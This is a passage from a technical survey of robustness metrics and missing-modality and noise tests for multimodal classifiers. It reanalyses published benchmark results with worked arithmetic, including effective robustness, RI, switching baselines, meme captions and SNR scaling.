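ρ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − β_LF] dσ

Since σ covers a range of length 1, each area is an average gap in percentage points. Liang and colleagues approximate the area from tests at a limited number of noise levels. The invented example below has three levels.

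| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Model | 90 | 65 | 22 |
| Model minus baseline | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Shifted baseline | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Model minus shifted baseline | 0 | −5 | −8 |

The trapezoid rule, a standard approximation, averages the gaps at the two ends of each interval and multiplies by the interval's width. It gives

τ = 0.5 × (10 + 5)/2 + 0.5 × (5 + 2)/2 = 5.5

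ρ = 0.5 × (0 − 5)/2 + 0.5 × (−5 − 8)/2 = −4.5

The model beats the baseline at every noise level and still has negative effective robustness.

The two results differ by exactly 10, the gap between the clean scores, and this is no accident. If shifting the baseline means adding the clean gap G = acc_0(f) − acc_0(LF) at every noise level, then

ρ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − acc_σ(LF) − G] dσ = τ(f) − G

Effective robustness can therefore be calculated from relative robustness and the two clean scores alone. It equals the baseline's average absolute drop minus the model's, which here is 25 − 29.5 = −4.5. The derivation assumes that the baseline's curve is shifted by adding a constant. Liang and colleagues say only that the curve is "shifted to match the initial accuracy", which most naturally means addition. Multiplying the baseline's curve by 90/80 instead would give 90, 67.5 and 22.5, and the model's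 effective robustness would be −1.4.

With an additive shift, the score has the same weakness as α. A model that ignores its input and always guesses would be right 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Noise can't lower its accuracy, so its average drop is zero and its effective robustness against the baseline above is +25. Its poor performance does show in its relative robustness, which is −45, so Liang and colleagues are right to ask for high values of both scores.

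The areas also depend on how the experimenter maps damage onto the scale from 0 to 1. In one of MultiBench's text tests, the noise level is the probability of replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, while in an audio test it is the standard deviation of the added noise. Scores of −4.5 on both text and audio therefore do not necessarily indicate equal fragility.

### Do accurate models really fall faster?

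Liang and colleagues plotted robustness against accuracy for the methods in MultiBench and found that the more accurate methods tended to have higher relative robustness but lower effective robustness, which they interpret as a trade-off. They say that several strong methods, including the multimodal transformer MulT, lose accuracy faster once differences in clean accuracy are adjusted for, and that very few models do well on both robustness scores.

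Part of this pattern may come from how the scores are defined. On any one dataset the baseline is fixed, so when ρ = τ − G, the slope of effective robustness against clean accuracy is the slope of relative robustness, minus one. Suppose that each extra point of clean accuracy adds an average of 0.6 points across the noise levels. Relative robustness then rises by 0.6 for each clean point, and effective robustness falls by 0.4. Any value between 0 and 1 produces both trends that Liang and colleagues found.

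Figures between 0 and 1 are to be expected, because heavy noise pushes all models towards guessing and so narrows the gaps between them. If guessing scores 10, a model that starts at 90 and keeps the same share of its advantage over guessing as the earlier baseline (80, 60 and 20) would score 90, 67.1 and 21.4. Its relative robustness is +6.4 and its effective robustness is −3.6. The two models are equally robust by the previous section's measure, but effective robustness makes the more accurate one appear to fall faster.

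The trade-off may still be real. MultiBench rescales scores before averaging them across datasets, so the equation may not hold exactly in the published plot, and MulT may well be fragile for reasons specific to that model. But a negative slope alone is weak evidence that improving accuracy reduces robustness. Plotting the loss above guessing against clean accuracy would be a better test, since equally robust models would then form a flat line.

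### A trend fitted to many models

MultiBench takes the idea of effective robustness from Taori and colleagues, but they calculate it differently. They collected 204 image classifiers trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained without any special attempt at robustness. For each changed test set, they plotted the standard models' accuracy on it against their accuracy on the ordinary test set and fitted a line, β. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line:

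ρ(f) = acc_2(f) − β(acc_1(f))

Here acc_1 is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc_2 is accuracy on the changed one. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On ImageNetV2, which repeats the original test set with newly collected images, the fit is almost perfect, so standard models with the same clean accuracy have nearly the same accuracy on the new images, whatever their architecture.

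Using an additive shift means assuming that each extra point of clean accuracy should add one point under test, whereas a fitted line estimates that relationship from the results of ordinary models. In the invented example, the shift gives a model with 90% clean accuracy an expected score of 70% at the middle noise level, so its actual score of 65% is 5 points below expectation. If ordinary models with 90% clean accuracy averaged 64% there, the fitted line would put the same model 1 point above the trend.

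The presumption can also fail in the other direction. ImageNet-A consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by at least 8 points for each extra point of clean accuracy. An additive shift would therefore make almost any newer model look very robust on this dataset.

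Even with a good trend line, a technique can lower a model's accuracy on both the original and changed test sets and still leave it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second score, τ, which is the model's accuracy on the changed test set with the technique minus its accuracy there without it. For example, on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations lie 6.7 points above the trend on average. But the average τ of those based on ResNet-50 is −8.5 points, so on average the network was more accurate on this test without the adversarial training.

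Fitting a trend requires results from many models, which multimodal benchmarks rarely have. Maharana and colleagues tested six models on VGGSound-2C. Two of them had nearly the same clean accuracy but differed by 8 points under corruption. A line fitted to these six results would be too uncertain to support a claim about a gain of 2 or 3 points. Taori and colleagues also warn that on other kinds of test the trend may have a different shape or depend on the architecture.

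Robustness terms and symbols vary in meaning between papers. "Relative robustness" is the share of the clean score kept in Maharana et al., the area between two curves in MultiBench, and a simple difference in accuracy in Taori et al. The symbol ρ stands for relative robustness in Maharana et al. but for effective robustness in the other two.

### Relative improvement and the model that ignores sound

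All the scores so far can apply to a model with a single input. Tian and Xu faced a problem that arises only with several. When they compared defences against adversarial perturbations, they measured accuracy with the sound attacked, with the frame attacked and with both attacked, and called the mean of the three Avg. They noticed that a defence could raise this average by making the model ignore one modality, since an attack on an ignored input does no harm. Such a model should do worse on clean clips, so they added the clean score to the comparison. For a defence m and an undefended network n, the relative improvement is

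RI = (clean_m + Avg_m) − (clean_n + Avg_n)

A network that uses only the video frame is an extreme test of the adjustment because it ignores sound completely. On Kinetics-Sounds, the undefended audio-visual network has a clean accuracy of 72.42% and an Avg of 23.61%, while the frame-only network has 66.08% and 34.50%. The frame-only network's RI is therefore (66.08 + 34.50) − (72.42 + 23.61) = +4.55, so by this measure, removing the sound improves audio-visual robustness. On MIT-MUSIC, the frame-only network's RI is −9.29.

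The result is positive because RI gives the clean score the same weight as the three attacks combined. On Kinetics-Sounds, dropping the sound lowers accuracy by 6.34 points on clean clips and by 7.63 when only the frame is attacked, but raises it by 29.68 when the sound is attacked and by 10.63 when both are. The average gain across the three attacks is 10.89 points, which exceeds the clean loss. On MIT-MUSIC, the frame-only network loses 33.65 points when the frame is attacked, much more than on Kinetics-Sounds, so its average across the attacks also falls.

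The problem also affects a real defence. PCL, which pushes the features of different classes apart, has an RI of +8.93 on Kinetics-Sounds. Its accuracy on clean clips is 64.50%, below that of the frame-only network, and drops only to 63.43% when the sound is attacked, so it seems to make hardly any use of the sound. Tian and Xu point out that PCL is biased towards vision and fails to learn an effective multimodal model despite its good RI. A simple safeguard would be to require that a defended model beat the best unimodal baseline on clean data before anyone computes its RI.

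### Average and worst case over sets of modalities

McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, consider models that may meet a different set of modalities in use than in training. They write p(E; T) for the score of a model trained on the set of modalities T and evaluated on the set E, and summarise all the possible evaluation sets with two numbers:

P(T) = the average of p(E; T) over all sets E

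R(T) = the lowest p(E; T) over all sets E

P stands for performance and R for robustness. Video, audio and text form seven non-empty sets of modalities, so one trained model has seven scores to summarise. Other versions of P and R cover cases where modalities go missing after training, new ones appear, or the model has to work with entirely different ones. To describe a method as a whole, P and R are either averaged over all the sets of modalities used for training, or the best value is taken.

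For example, Ma and colleagues' model for Hateful Memes, trained on complete memes, has an AUROC of 70.2 with both inputs, 55.7 with text alone and 54.9 with the image alone. This gives P = 60.3 and R = 54.9. The version for missing modalities excludes the result with both inputs, so P falls to 55.3 while R stays the same.

R detects the shortcut that RI misses. A frame-only network must guess when it receives only sound, so its worst-case accuracy on the 27 classes of Kinetics-Sounds is about 3.7%. However, R often depends mainly on the weakest modality in the dataset. Tian and Xu's sound-only network reached 35.99% on Kinetics-Sounds, and a similar audio-visual network would probably not do much better without the picture, however well it fused the two modalities. To judge the model rather than the dataset, researchers should compare each score with that of a unimodal baseline for the same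 input.

P gives every set of modalities equal weight, which is appropriate for few real devices. A system that is right 72% of the time with sound and picture, 60% with the picture alone and 20% with sound alone has a P of 50.7%. If its microphone fails on 2% of clips and its camera never fails, its accuracy in use will be about 71.8%. When the failure rates are known, an average weighted by them is the better summary.

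Neither number is adjusted for clean accuracy or for guessing, so ratios between scores should be interpreted with care. McKinzie and colleagues report that their training techniques improve robustness by a factor of 1.5 to 4. A fourfold gain could raise a worst-case score from 2 to 8 or from 20 to 80, and only the second would make the model useful.

### Choosing a score

Someone choosing a model for a known kind of input damage should compare raw scores under that damage. The drop from clean accuracy is irrelevant to this choice, because users experience only the accuracy that remains.

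The loss above guessing is the safest simple measure of how badly one kind of damage hurts a model, and the only one here that allows even a rough comparison between AUROC and accuracy. If the damage is a missing modality, the score of a model that never had that modality is a more demanding baseline than guessing.

A claim that a new training method makes models more robust requires evidence that the treated model outperforms the untreated one on perturbed inputs by more than the difference in their clean scores predicts. If enough ordinary models exist, a trend fitted to their scores can provide that prediction. Otherwise, comparing models with equal clean accuracy is more convincing than using MultiBench's effective robustness, which on the additive reading gives no information beyond the scores used to compute it. For a defence against attacks, RI is informative only alongside the unimodal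 baselines. R suits a system that must keep working whichever sensor fails.

If a paper reports the clean score, the chance-level score, the unimodal baselines and the score under each condition, readers can compute every measure in this section except the height above a fitted trend.

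## Tests that remove a modality

These tests remove one modality, such as the text or the sound, and score the model again. The experimenter must decide what the model receives in place of the missing input, whether its training data also has gaps, and which examples lose which modality. Papers make these choices differently, which can change a score by ten points or more.

### What the model receives instead

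The easiest way to represent a missing modality is to replace its features with zeros. *MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recognising emotion and sentiment, does this. *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting* (Tsai, Yen and colleagues, 2025) also uses zeros when training models to cope with missing inputs on data about pet adoptions, holiday rentals and classified adverts.

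Replacing a modality with zeros can bias the prediction, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each action by adding a contribution from the sound, a contribution from the frame and a fixed offset. On an average clip, the sound adds 3 points to "chopping wood" and 1 to "tap dancing", so training has produced an offset of −2 for chopping wood, which keeps it from being predicted too often, and 0 for tap dancing. In one clip, the frame adds 4 points to chopping wood and 3 to tap dancing. With zeros for the sound, chopping wood scores 4 − 2 = 2 and tap dancing scores 3, so the classifier predicts tap dancing. With the average sound features, chopping wood scores 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 and tap dancing scores 1 + 3 = 4, so it predicts chopping wood. The prediction changes even though neither replacement contains any information about this clip.

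*Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition* replaces missing text with an empty string and a missing picture with a blank image whose pixels are all set to 1. The transformer still splits the blank image into patches and processes them like parts of a real photograph. It therefore cannot distinguish a missing picture from a real blank one unless some other signal marks the difference.

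Ma and colleagues mask the missing modality. Each position in a transformer computes a weighted average over the other positions, with weights that add up to 100%. If the words normally get 60% of the weight and the image patches 40%, blank patches used in place of a missing image may still get a large share. A mask sets their weight to zero and rescales the words' share to 100%. McKinzie and colleagues get a similar effect with separate encoders by averaging the features of the modalities that are present.

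Other methods try to reconstruct what is missing. SMIL (2021) estimates the missing features by Bayesian meta-learning, which roughly means training a model to learn the estimate from few complete examples. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (Reza, Patil and colleagues) approximates the summary vector of the missing modality using only the input that remains. Reconstruction can give the rest of the network the kind of input it was trained on, but it can't recover facts about an example that the remaining input doesn't contain.

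Running one trained model with each stand-in in turn would take little compute and show directly how much the choice matters. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Ma and colleagues on masks in training. Their improved ViLT has three summary tokens, one for the image, one for the text and one for both, and masks keep the image and text tokens from attending to the other modality. When 10% of the MM-IMDb test films have text, this model has a macro F1 of 37.3 with the masks and 23.0 without them, the latter about the same as plain ViLT.

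### Text missing only at test time

Ma and colleagues trained ViLT on complete examples and tested it with 30% of the texts, as described earlier, and also with 10%.

| Dataset and metric | All texts | 30% of texts | 10% of texts | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb, macro F1 | 55.3 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| UPMC Food-101, accuracy | 91.9 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes, AUROC | 70.2 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

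When only 10% of the texts remain, the model falls even further below the image-only model on MM-IMDb and Food-101, but it still outperforms the image-only model on Hateful Memes.

The Food-101 scores allow a closer look, because accuracy is a plain average over examples. Assume that the texts go missing at random, so that the model is right on 91.9% of the examples that still have text. Its accuracy on the examples without text must then be

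(65.9 − 0.3 × 91.9) / 0.7 = 54.8% in the 30% test, and

(58.4 − 0.1 × 91.9) / 0.9 = 54.7% in the 10% test.

These two figures come from separate tests and agree almost exactly, which gives some support to the assumption. A ViLT trained on pictures with text therefore recognises about 55% of dishes from the picture alone, compared with 71.5% for a ViLT trained only on pictures, whose picture encoder has the same design. Training with text seems to have lowered the model's picture-only accuracy by about 17 points, probably because the text made it less necessary to learn to use the pictures.

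By the same arithmetic, the two-modality model scores about 91.9 − 37.2m when a share m of the texts is missing. This is above 71.5 as long as m is less than 0.55, so someone who expects to lose fewer than half of the texts is better off with the two-modality model, even without protection against missing text.

Ma and colleagues report that their two-modality model scores 35.0 on MM-IMDb with no text, which is higher than its score with text for 10% or 30% of the films. This figure looks wrong, since adding a few plot summaries can hardly make the model that much worse. If macro F1 behaves roughly like an average over films, the other results imply a score of about 20 without text. The image-only model also scores exactly 35.0, so the figure may well have been copied from there. A lower score would strengthen their conclusion that the model relies too heavily on text.

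They also compared fusion at the first layer with fusion at the last layer.

| Dataset | Early, all texts | Late, all texts | Early, 30% of texts | Late, 30% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 55.3 | 54.9 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| UPMC Food-101 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 57.8 |

They conclude that the best fusion strategy depends on the dataset, but the evidence for this is limited. On MM-IMDb, the gap between early and late fusion is 0.2 points, too small to support a preference, and a later automated search for the most robust fusion layer with 10% of the texts chose late fusion. On Hateful Memes, early fusion scores higher with missing text, but it was already 5.7 points ahead with complete inputs. It loses 49.5% of its clean advantage over guessing, while late fusion loses 46.2%. The clearest difference is on Food-101, where the clean scores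 are equal and late fusion is 3.2 points better when text is missing. Their advice to try both strategies is still sound.

Searching for a fusion layer doesn't help by itself. On MM-IMDb, ViLT with only the searched fusion strategy scored 28.6 with 30% of the texts and 17.3 with 10%, below plain ViLT both times. Adding training on image-only, text-only and complete inputs raised the scores to 41.8 and 37.3.

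### A baseline that switches models

Before crediting a new method with robustness, it is worth asking what two ordinary models could do. A system could check whether an example has text, then use the image-text model if it does and the image-only model if it doesn't. Ma and colleagues list the scores of both models but don't combine them. On Food-101, with a share k of the texts left, the switching system would have an accuracy of

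k × 91.9 + (1 − k) × 71.5.

That is about 77.6% when 30% of the texts are available and 73.5% when 10% are. These figures are calculated, since nobody ran this system, and they assume that texts are deleted at random, so that examples with and without text are equally hard on average. If the dishes without text also had poor photographs, the system would do worse.

Plain ViLT scores 65.9% and 58.4% in the same two tests, so switching would gain about 12 and 15 points. The improved method of Ma and colleagues scores 73.3% with 10% of the texts, almost exactly what switching would give. On the examples without text, it seems to match the accuracy of an image-only model but not exceed it. They acknowledge something similar, writing that their training can only ensure that the multimodal model is no worse than a unimodal one.

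The scores on the other two datasets can be estimated in a similar way, but more roughly. The F1 for one genre is twice the number of correct assignments, divided by the number of assignments plus the number of true labels for that genre. If both models assign genres about equally often, the combined score is close to the weighted average of their scores. For MM-IMDb, this average is 41.1 with 30% of the texts and 37.0 with 10%, compared with 41.8 and 37.3 for the improved method.

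AUROC measures how often a system scores the hateful meme higher in a pair of one hateful and one non-hateful meme. With 30% of the texts left, 42% of the pairs consist of one meme with text and one without, and the switching system would have to compare scores from two different models. If it ranked 63% of these mixed pairs correctly, about midway between the two models' own scores, its AUROC would be 60.5, or 57.7 with 10% of the texts. Plain ViLT scores about the same. The improved method scores 59.6 with 10% of the texts, so Hateful Memes may be the only one of the three datasets on which it outperforms switching.

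Switching requires keeping two models in memory, or seven with three modalities. It also works only if the system can detect that an input is missing, which is easy with an empty text field but harder with a microphone that records only hiss. A single robust network can therefore be worth having even if it only matches the switching score. But a method that scores well below switching has not solved the problem on that dataset, however much it improves on plain ViLT.

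### Gaps in the training data as well

Modalities can be missing from training data for the same reasons they are missing in use, and *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, 2026) also lists cost as a reason. But most studies remove modalities only at test time, as *Exploring Missing Modality in Multimodal Egocentric Datasets* (Ramazanova, 2025) notes, and only a handful cover both training and testing.

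*Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition* introduced a test protocol and a method called missing-aware prompts. By default, 70% of the examples are incomplete in both training and testing. In the missing-text case, the incomplete examples have only an image, and in the missing-image case they have only text. In the missing-both case, half of them have only an image and half have only text, so each modality is present in 65% of all examples.

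The method leaves the weights of a pretrained ViLT unchanged. The researchers train three sets of extra vectors, called prompts, for complete, text-only and image-only examples, and the model adds the set that matches each example. Each set has 16 vectors for each of the first six layers. The 288 vectors contain about 221,000 parameters in total, compared with ViLT's 113 million. The choice of prompts also marks which input is a dummy, which solves the problem of the blank photograph. Input-level prompts join the sequence that the layer processes, while attention-level prompts only add entries for the other positions to attend to, which leaves the sequence length unchanged.

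The table gives results when all of the images and 30% of the texts are available in both training and testing. The first two rows are from a side experiment by Ma and colleagues with the same set-up, and the other three are from the prompting paper.

| Model | MM-IMDb | Food-101 | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT fine-tuned on incomplete data | 40.4 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Improved ViLT of Ma and colleagues | 46.6 | 77.5 | 61.2 |
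| Frozen ViLT with a trained classifier | 35.1 | 66.3 | 60.8 |
| The same with attention-level prompts | 38.2 | 72.6 | 62.2 |
| The same with input-level prompts | 39.2 | 74.5 | 59.1 |

Prompts improve on the frozen model in five of the six comparisons. The exception is input-level prompts on Hateful Memes. The researchers attribute this result to the dataset's short texts, since 16 extra vectors have a larger effect on a short sequence.

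The frozen model is an easy baseline to beat, however, because only its last layers were trained for the task. On MM-IMDb, in the missing-both case, it scores 36.3, compared with 42.7 for input-level prompts and 46.5 for fine-tuning all of ViLT. The main advantage of prompts is therefore efficiency, since they provide most of the gain with 0.2% of the trainable weights. The researchers found that an equally large addition to the classifier brings no clear improvement. A further control could use the same prompts for every example, which would separate the benefit of indicating what is missing from the benefit of having prompts at all.

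The Food-101 column shows why comparisons between papers need caution. Fine-tuning on incomplete data scored 44.3%, while the frozen model scored 66.3% under nominally the same protocol. A fully trained network should do at least as well as one with a frozen body, and an image-only model reaches 71.5%, so the 44.3% looks more like a failed training run than a finding about missing text. Ma and colleagues conclude from it that simply training with missing modalities does not work, but in their own table such training raises the MM-IMDb score from 31.2 to 40.4.

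They also write that this approach does worse than an image-only model on Food-101 and Hateful Memes. But the row labelled "Image only" in that table repeats the scores of plain ViLT with 30% of the texts. The true image-only score for Hateful Memes is 56.3, which the fine-tuned model beats by 3.4 points.

Training on incomplete examples can also hurt a model that is later used on complete data. The prompting study trained versions of its model with 10%, 70% and 90% of the examples incomplete and tested each at several missing rates. The 10% version was much better when few inputs were missing, while the 90% version was competitive with the others at high missing rates. Training and testing only at 70% would not reveal this trade-off.

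### Captions that stay in the picture

For memes, the missing input is usually text that a program failed to read. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues, 2026) studies this on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19 and politics. HarMeme's labels differ from those of Hateful Memes, and the paper reports F1, so its scores can't be compared with the AUROC figures above.

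Their network starts from the text and image features of CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with captions. It passes the two sets of features separately through the same small network and adds the resulting class scores. If the text is missing, it uses the scores from the picture alone. They compared it with three earlier models and with a version they built that fuses the features first. The table shows F1 scores for classifying COVID-19 memes as harmful or harmless, with inputs deleted only at test time.

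| Model | All texts | 70% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENTA | 80.8 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| MMBT | 78.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 57.0 |
| VisualBERT | 77.6 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| Their network, fused features | 80.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 17.3 |
| Their network, separate scores | 78.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 61.0 |

Keeping the modalities separate lowers the score by 2.1 points on complete memes but raises it by 43.7 points when only 10% have text. The fused version scores 17.3 in the latter case, close to what a detector would get if it flagged harmful memes only when it had their text. If that detector had 80.8% precision and recall on memes with text and flagged nothing else, its F1 for the harmful class would be about 15.

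The separate version leads MMBT by 0.7 points at 70% and 0.1 at 50%, so its advantage is mainly in the extreme cases. It scores 51.1 on the COVID-19 memes when distinguishing three degrees of harm without text, compared with 38.1 for VisualBERT and 29.0 for MMBT. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on pictures, so these results don't show whether the network would beat switching to one.

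Adding the scores also limits what the network can represent. It can learn that a picture of a skunk and the phrase "love the way you smell today" are hateful together and harmless apart, because two moderate scores can add up to more than the threshold. But the skunk adds the same amount to the total whatever the phrase. Hateful Memes was designed to make combinations of image and text matter, so the drop in performance on its complete memes could be larger than 2.1 points.

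Breiteneder and colleagues also measured how well three optical character recognition (OCR) programs read the memes. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text) was 52% for PaddleOCR, 55% for EasyOCR and 81% for Tesseract. When they replaced the correct text with PaddleOCR's output, MOMENTA's three-class F1 fell from 52.1 to 40.8 and their own network's fell from 54.2 to 50.0. In practice, garbled text may be a more common problem than missing text.

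A meme's words are printed on the picture, where OCR can read them, and this complicates every deletion test on memes. The experimenters remove the separate text input, but Ma and colleagues, Breiteneder and colleagues, and *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition* don't describe erasing the words from the image. A meme "without text" in these tests presumably still shows its caption.

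Removing a meme's separate text input leaves the same words printed in the image. This probably makes little difference for ViLT, whose AUROC on Hateful Memes is 56.3 from images alone, so it can't be reading much of the printed text. A model that reads text in images well would lose almost nothing when the separate text is removed, and its steady score would look like robustness to a missing modality even though the words were still available. The effect may already be present in the HarMeme results, since CLIP's image features can respond to printed words.

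Whether the captions are erased also changes what an ideal model could achieve. A model can tell apart the two memes that share the skunk picture only if the captions remain and it can read them.

Both versions of the test are useful if the paper says which one it ran. Leaving the caption in the image imitates a failed OCR program. Painting over the caption shows how much the model depends on the words, and is the only version that removes the text for models that can read it from the image. The difference between the two scores would measure how much a model reads from the image.

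### Removing sound or video

McKinzie and colleagues tested every combination of training and test modalities on Kinetics-400, the dataset from which Kinetics-Sounds was drawn. These are the accuracies for a model that they first trained on unlabelled video to produce similar features for matching sound and pictures, then fine-tuned on labelled clips with sound, video or both.

| Trained on | Tested on video | Tested on sound | Tested on both |
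|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 67.1 | 2.3 | 67.0 |
| Sound | 4.9 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Both | 47.0 | 11.1 | 70.5 |

Compared with training on video alone, training with sound raises the score by 3.4 points when the sound is present and lowers it by 20.1 when it is missing. If a share m of the clips loses its soundtrack at random, the model trained on both scores 70.5 − 23.5m, so it beats the video-only model only while m is below about 0.14, or one clip in seven. On Food-101 the break-even point was 55%, because text adds far more to pictures of food than sound adds to videos of actions.

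Fine-tuning causes much of the loss. When McKinzie and colleagues froze the pretrained encoders and trained only a linear classifier on top, the model trained on both audio and video scored 50.2% on video alone, 5.6 points below the 55.8% of the model trained only on video. With fine-tuning, the gap was 20.1 points. The frozen model scores much lower than the fine-tuned one on complete clips, at 57.9%, but slightly higher on video alone.

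The loss is smaller on AudioSet, with models fine-tuned on about 19,000 labelled clips. Given only sound, a model trained on sound and video has a mean average precision of 38.4, against 39.5 for a model trained on sound alone. Given only video, it scores 22.5, against 25.6 for a model trained on video alone. The gap for video is larger when the models are pretrained as masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. The model trained on both then scores 9.1 from video, against 17.7 for the one trained on video alone.

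*On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* is best known for improving robustness by a factor of 1.5 to 4, but that result mostly concerns new or substituted modalities rather than deleted ones. One of its two techniques, Modality Augmented Self-Distillation, uses unlabelled clips to teach the model to give the same answers from modalities missing from the labelled data as from those present in it. This helps when a new modality appears in use or when one replaces another. If the labelled data already contain every modality, the model has nothing left to learn from this technique. On AudioSet, the average score with modalities missing at test time is 31.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.3 with both techniques, while the worst-case score rises from 23.6 to 24.1. On Kinetics-400, the same average stays at 29.1 when the unlabelled clips come from Kinetics but rises to 37.7 when they come from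 AudioSet.

The unimodal baselines from earlier sections give scores to beat in deletion tests on the smaller audio-visual datasets. On the original AV-MNIST, a switching system that loses 70% of the recordings would score 0.3 × 95.0 + 0.7 × 72.8 = 79.5%, and one that loses 70% of the images would score 88.8%. On Tian and Xu's version of Kinetics-Sounds, a switching system that loses 70% of the soundtracks would score 68.0%, less than two points above a network that never uses sound. AV-MNIST therefore leaves much more room to show whether a method uses the remaining inputs well. These figures are again calculated rather than measured, and they assume random deletion.

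### Three benchmarks from 2026

Several recent benchmarks try to standardise how modalities are deleted, and they differ mainly in which ones they delete and how often. *MissMAC-Bench* (2026) covers four datasets of speech and video labelled for sentiment or emotion (CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI, IEMOCAP and MELD). Its tests include fixed patterns, in which the same modalities are always missing, and random ones. Model rankings differ between datasets even when nothing is missing. MTMD outperforms BBFN on CMU-MOSI, with a seven-class accuracy of 47.5% against 45.9%, but trails it on MELD, with 57.7% against 59.6%.

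Pham and colleagues test models when some modalities go missing more often than others, using three of the same datasets and a Chinese one, CH-SIMS. In the shared setting, each of the three modalities (sound, video and language) has the same chance of being missing from an example. In the imbalanced setting, the chances differ but have roughly the same average, for instance 20%, 50% and 80% instead of 50% for each. At that average rate, the accuracy of a model called GCNet on CMU-MOSI, where the task is to tell positive from negative opinions, falls from 65.2% in the shared setting to 55.6% in the imbalanced one. Another model, Ada2I, falls from 70.4% to 57.5% at a lower average rate.

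Imbalance alone may not be the cause, because language has the highest missing rate in all the three-modality tests. Pham and colleagues say they chose this to reflect language's dominant role in many such models. The models therefore lose more of their best input whenever the rates become unequal. Their tests with only sound and language support this explanation. GCNet scored 73.8% when sound was missing from 40% of examples and language from 20%, against 70.1% when each was missing from 30%. It scored 66.5% when sound was missing from 30% and language from 70%, against 73.6% when each was missing from 50%. Results vary a good deal between runs, but the scores of another model, RedCore, changed in the same directions. Repeating the three-modality tests with sound missing most often would show whether the loss of language explains the results.

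The rates are not exactly what they seem either. Pham and colleagues exclude examples in which everything is missing, since a model can't learn from an empty input. If each of three modalities disappears with probability r and the fully empty cases are thrown out, the share of examples missing any one modality is

(r − r³) / (1 − r³).

If the masks follow the published formula, the share of data removed at r = 0.7 would be 54%, not 70%. The paired imbalanced setting, with rates of 40%, 80% and 90%, would remove 16%, 72% and 86%, or 58% on average, which is somewhat more than the shared test it is meant to match. At the lowest level the difference is only about one point, so it can't explain Ada2I's large drop there.

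They also propose a Modality Equity Index, which is meant to show whether a model draws evenly on its inputs. They remove modalities in every possible combination, measure how large and how consistent the drops are for each modality, and convert the results into shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ that add up to 1. The index is then

(log 3 − H) / log 3, where H = −log(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²).

The index is 0 when the three modalities have equal shares (the sum of squares is 1/3, so H = log 3) and 1 when one modality is responsible for everything (H = 0). The text of the paper describes the opposite scale, with 1 for perfect balance. Readers therefore have to check the code to find out whether a high value means balance or imbalance before they can use the published values, which are mostly below 25% on IEMOCAP and typically 70% to 90% on CMU-MOSI.

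*MuteBench* (2026) tests missing inputs on medical data, using nine datasets from six clinical and physiological domains, with more than 390,000 samples in total. About 71% of the samples come from a single sleep dataset, so a score pooled over all samples would mostly reflect performance on sleep recordings. Like the other benchmarks, it drops whole modalities with a set probability. It also blanks out stretches of time in individual channels, as happens when a patient moves and a sensor loses contact.

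"A missing rate of 70%" means different things in different papers. With two modalities, the missing-both case of *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition* leaves 30% of examples complete and removes each modality from 35%. The formula of Pham and colleagues would leave 18% complete and remove each modality from 41%. Ma and colleagues use the percentage for the texts that remain, so 70% is a mild test and 30% a severe one.

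Partial deletion, as in *MuteBench*, would also suit AVE, because AVE labels events second by second. A model that still names the event during a gap in the sound must be using the picture or the sound before and after the gap. Running the model again with the whole soundtrack removed would show which.

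## Tests that add noise and other corruption

Corruption tests show whether a model relies less on an input as that input gets worse, which deletion tests can't show. A noisy soundtrack, unlike a missing one, gives the model no clear sign that it should rely on the picture instead.

### Noise in decibels

The simplest corruption is additive Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to the recording. These numbers come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of them lie between −σ and σ.

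Whether a given σ drowns the sound depends on how loud the sound is. The usual measure of loudness is the root-mean-square (RMS) level, which is the square root of the average squared measurement. For Gaussian noise, the RMS level is σ. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the two levels in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise) = 20 log₁₀(RMS_signal / RMS_noise)

P is power, the average squared measurement. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the sound, and each 10 dB below that multiplies the noise power by ten.

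If σ is 0.05, a clip with an RMS level of 0.1 has an SNR of 20 log₁₀(2), or about +6 dB, so the sound has four times the power of the noise. A quieter clip with an RMS level of 0.02 has an SNR of about −8 dB, so the sound has less than a sixth of the noise's power. The same σ therefore makes the test harder on quieter clips, and a model can look fragile on a dataset merely because the recordings are quiet.

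The remedy is to scale the noise to each clip. Maharana and colleagues multiply the raw noise, which has power P_n, by

β = √(P_signal / (10^(SNR/10) × P_n))

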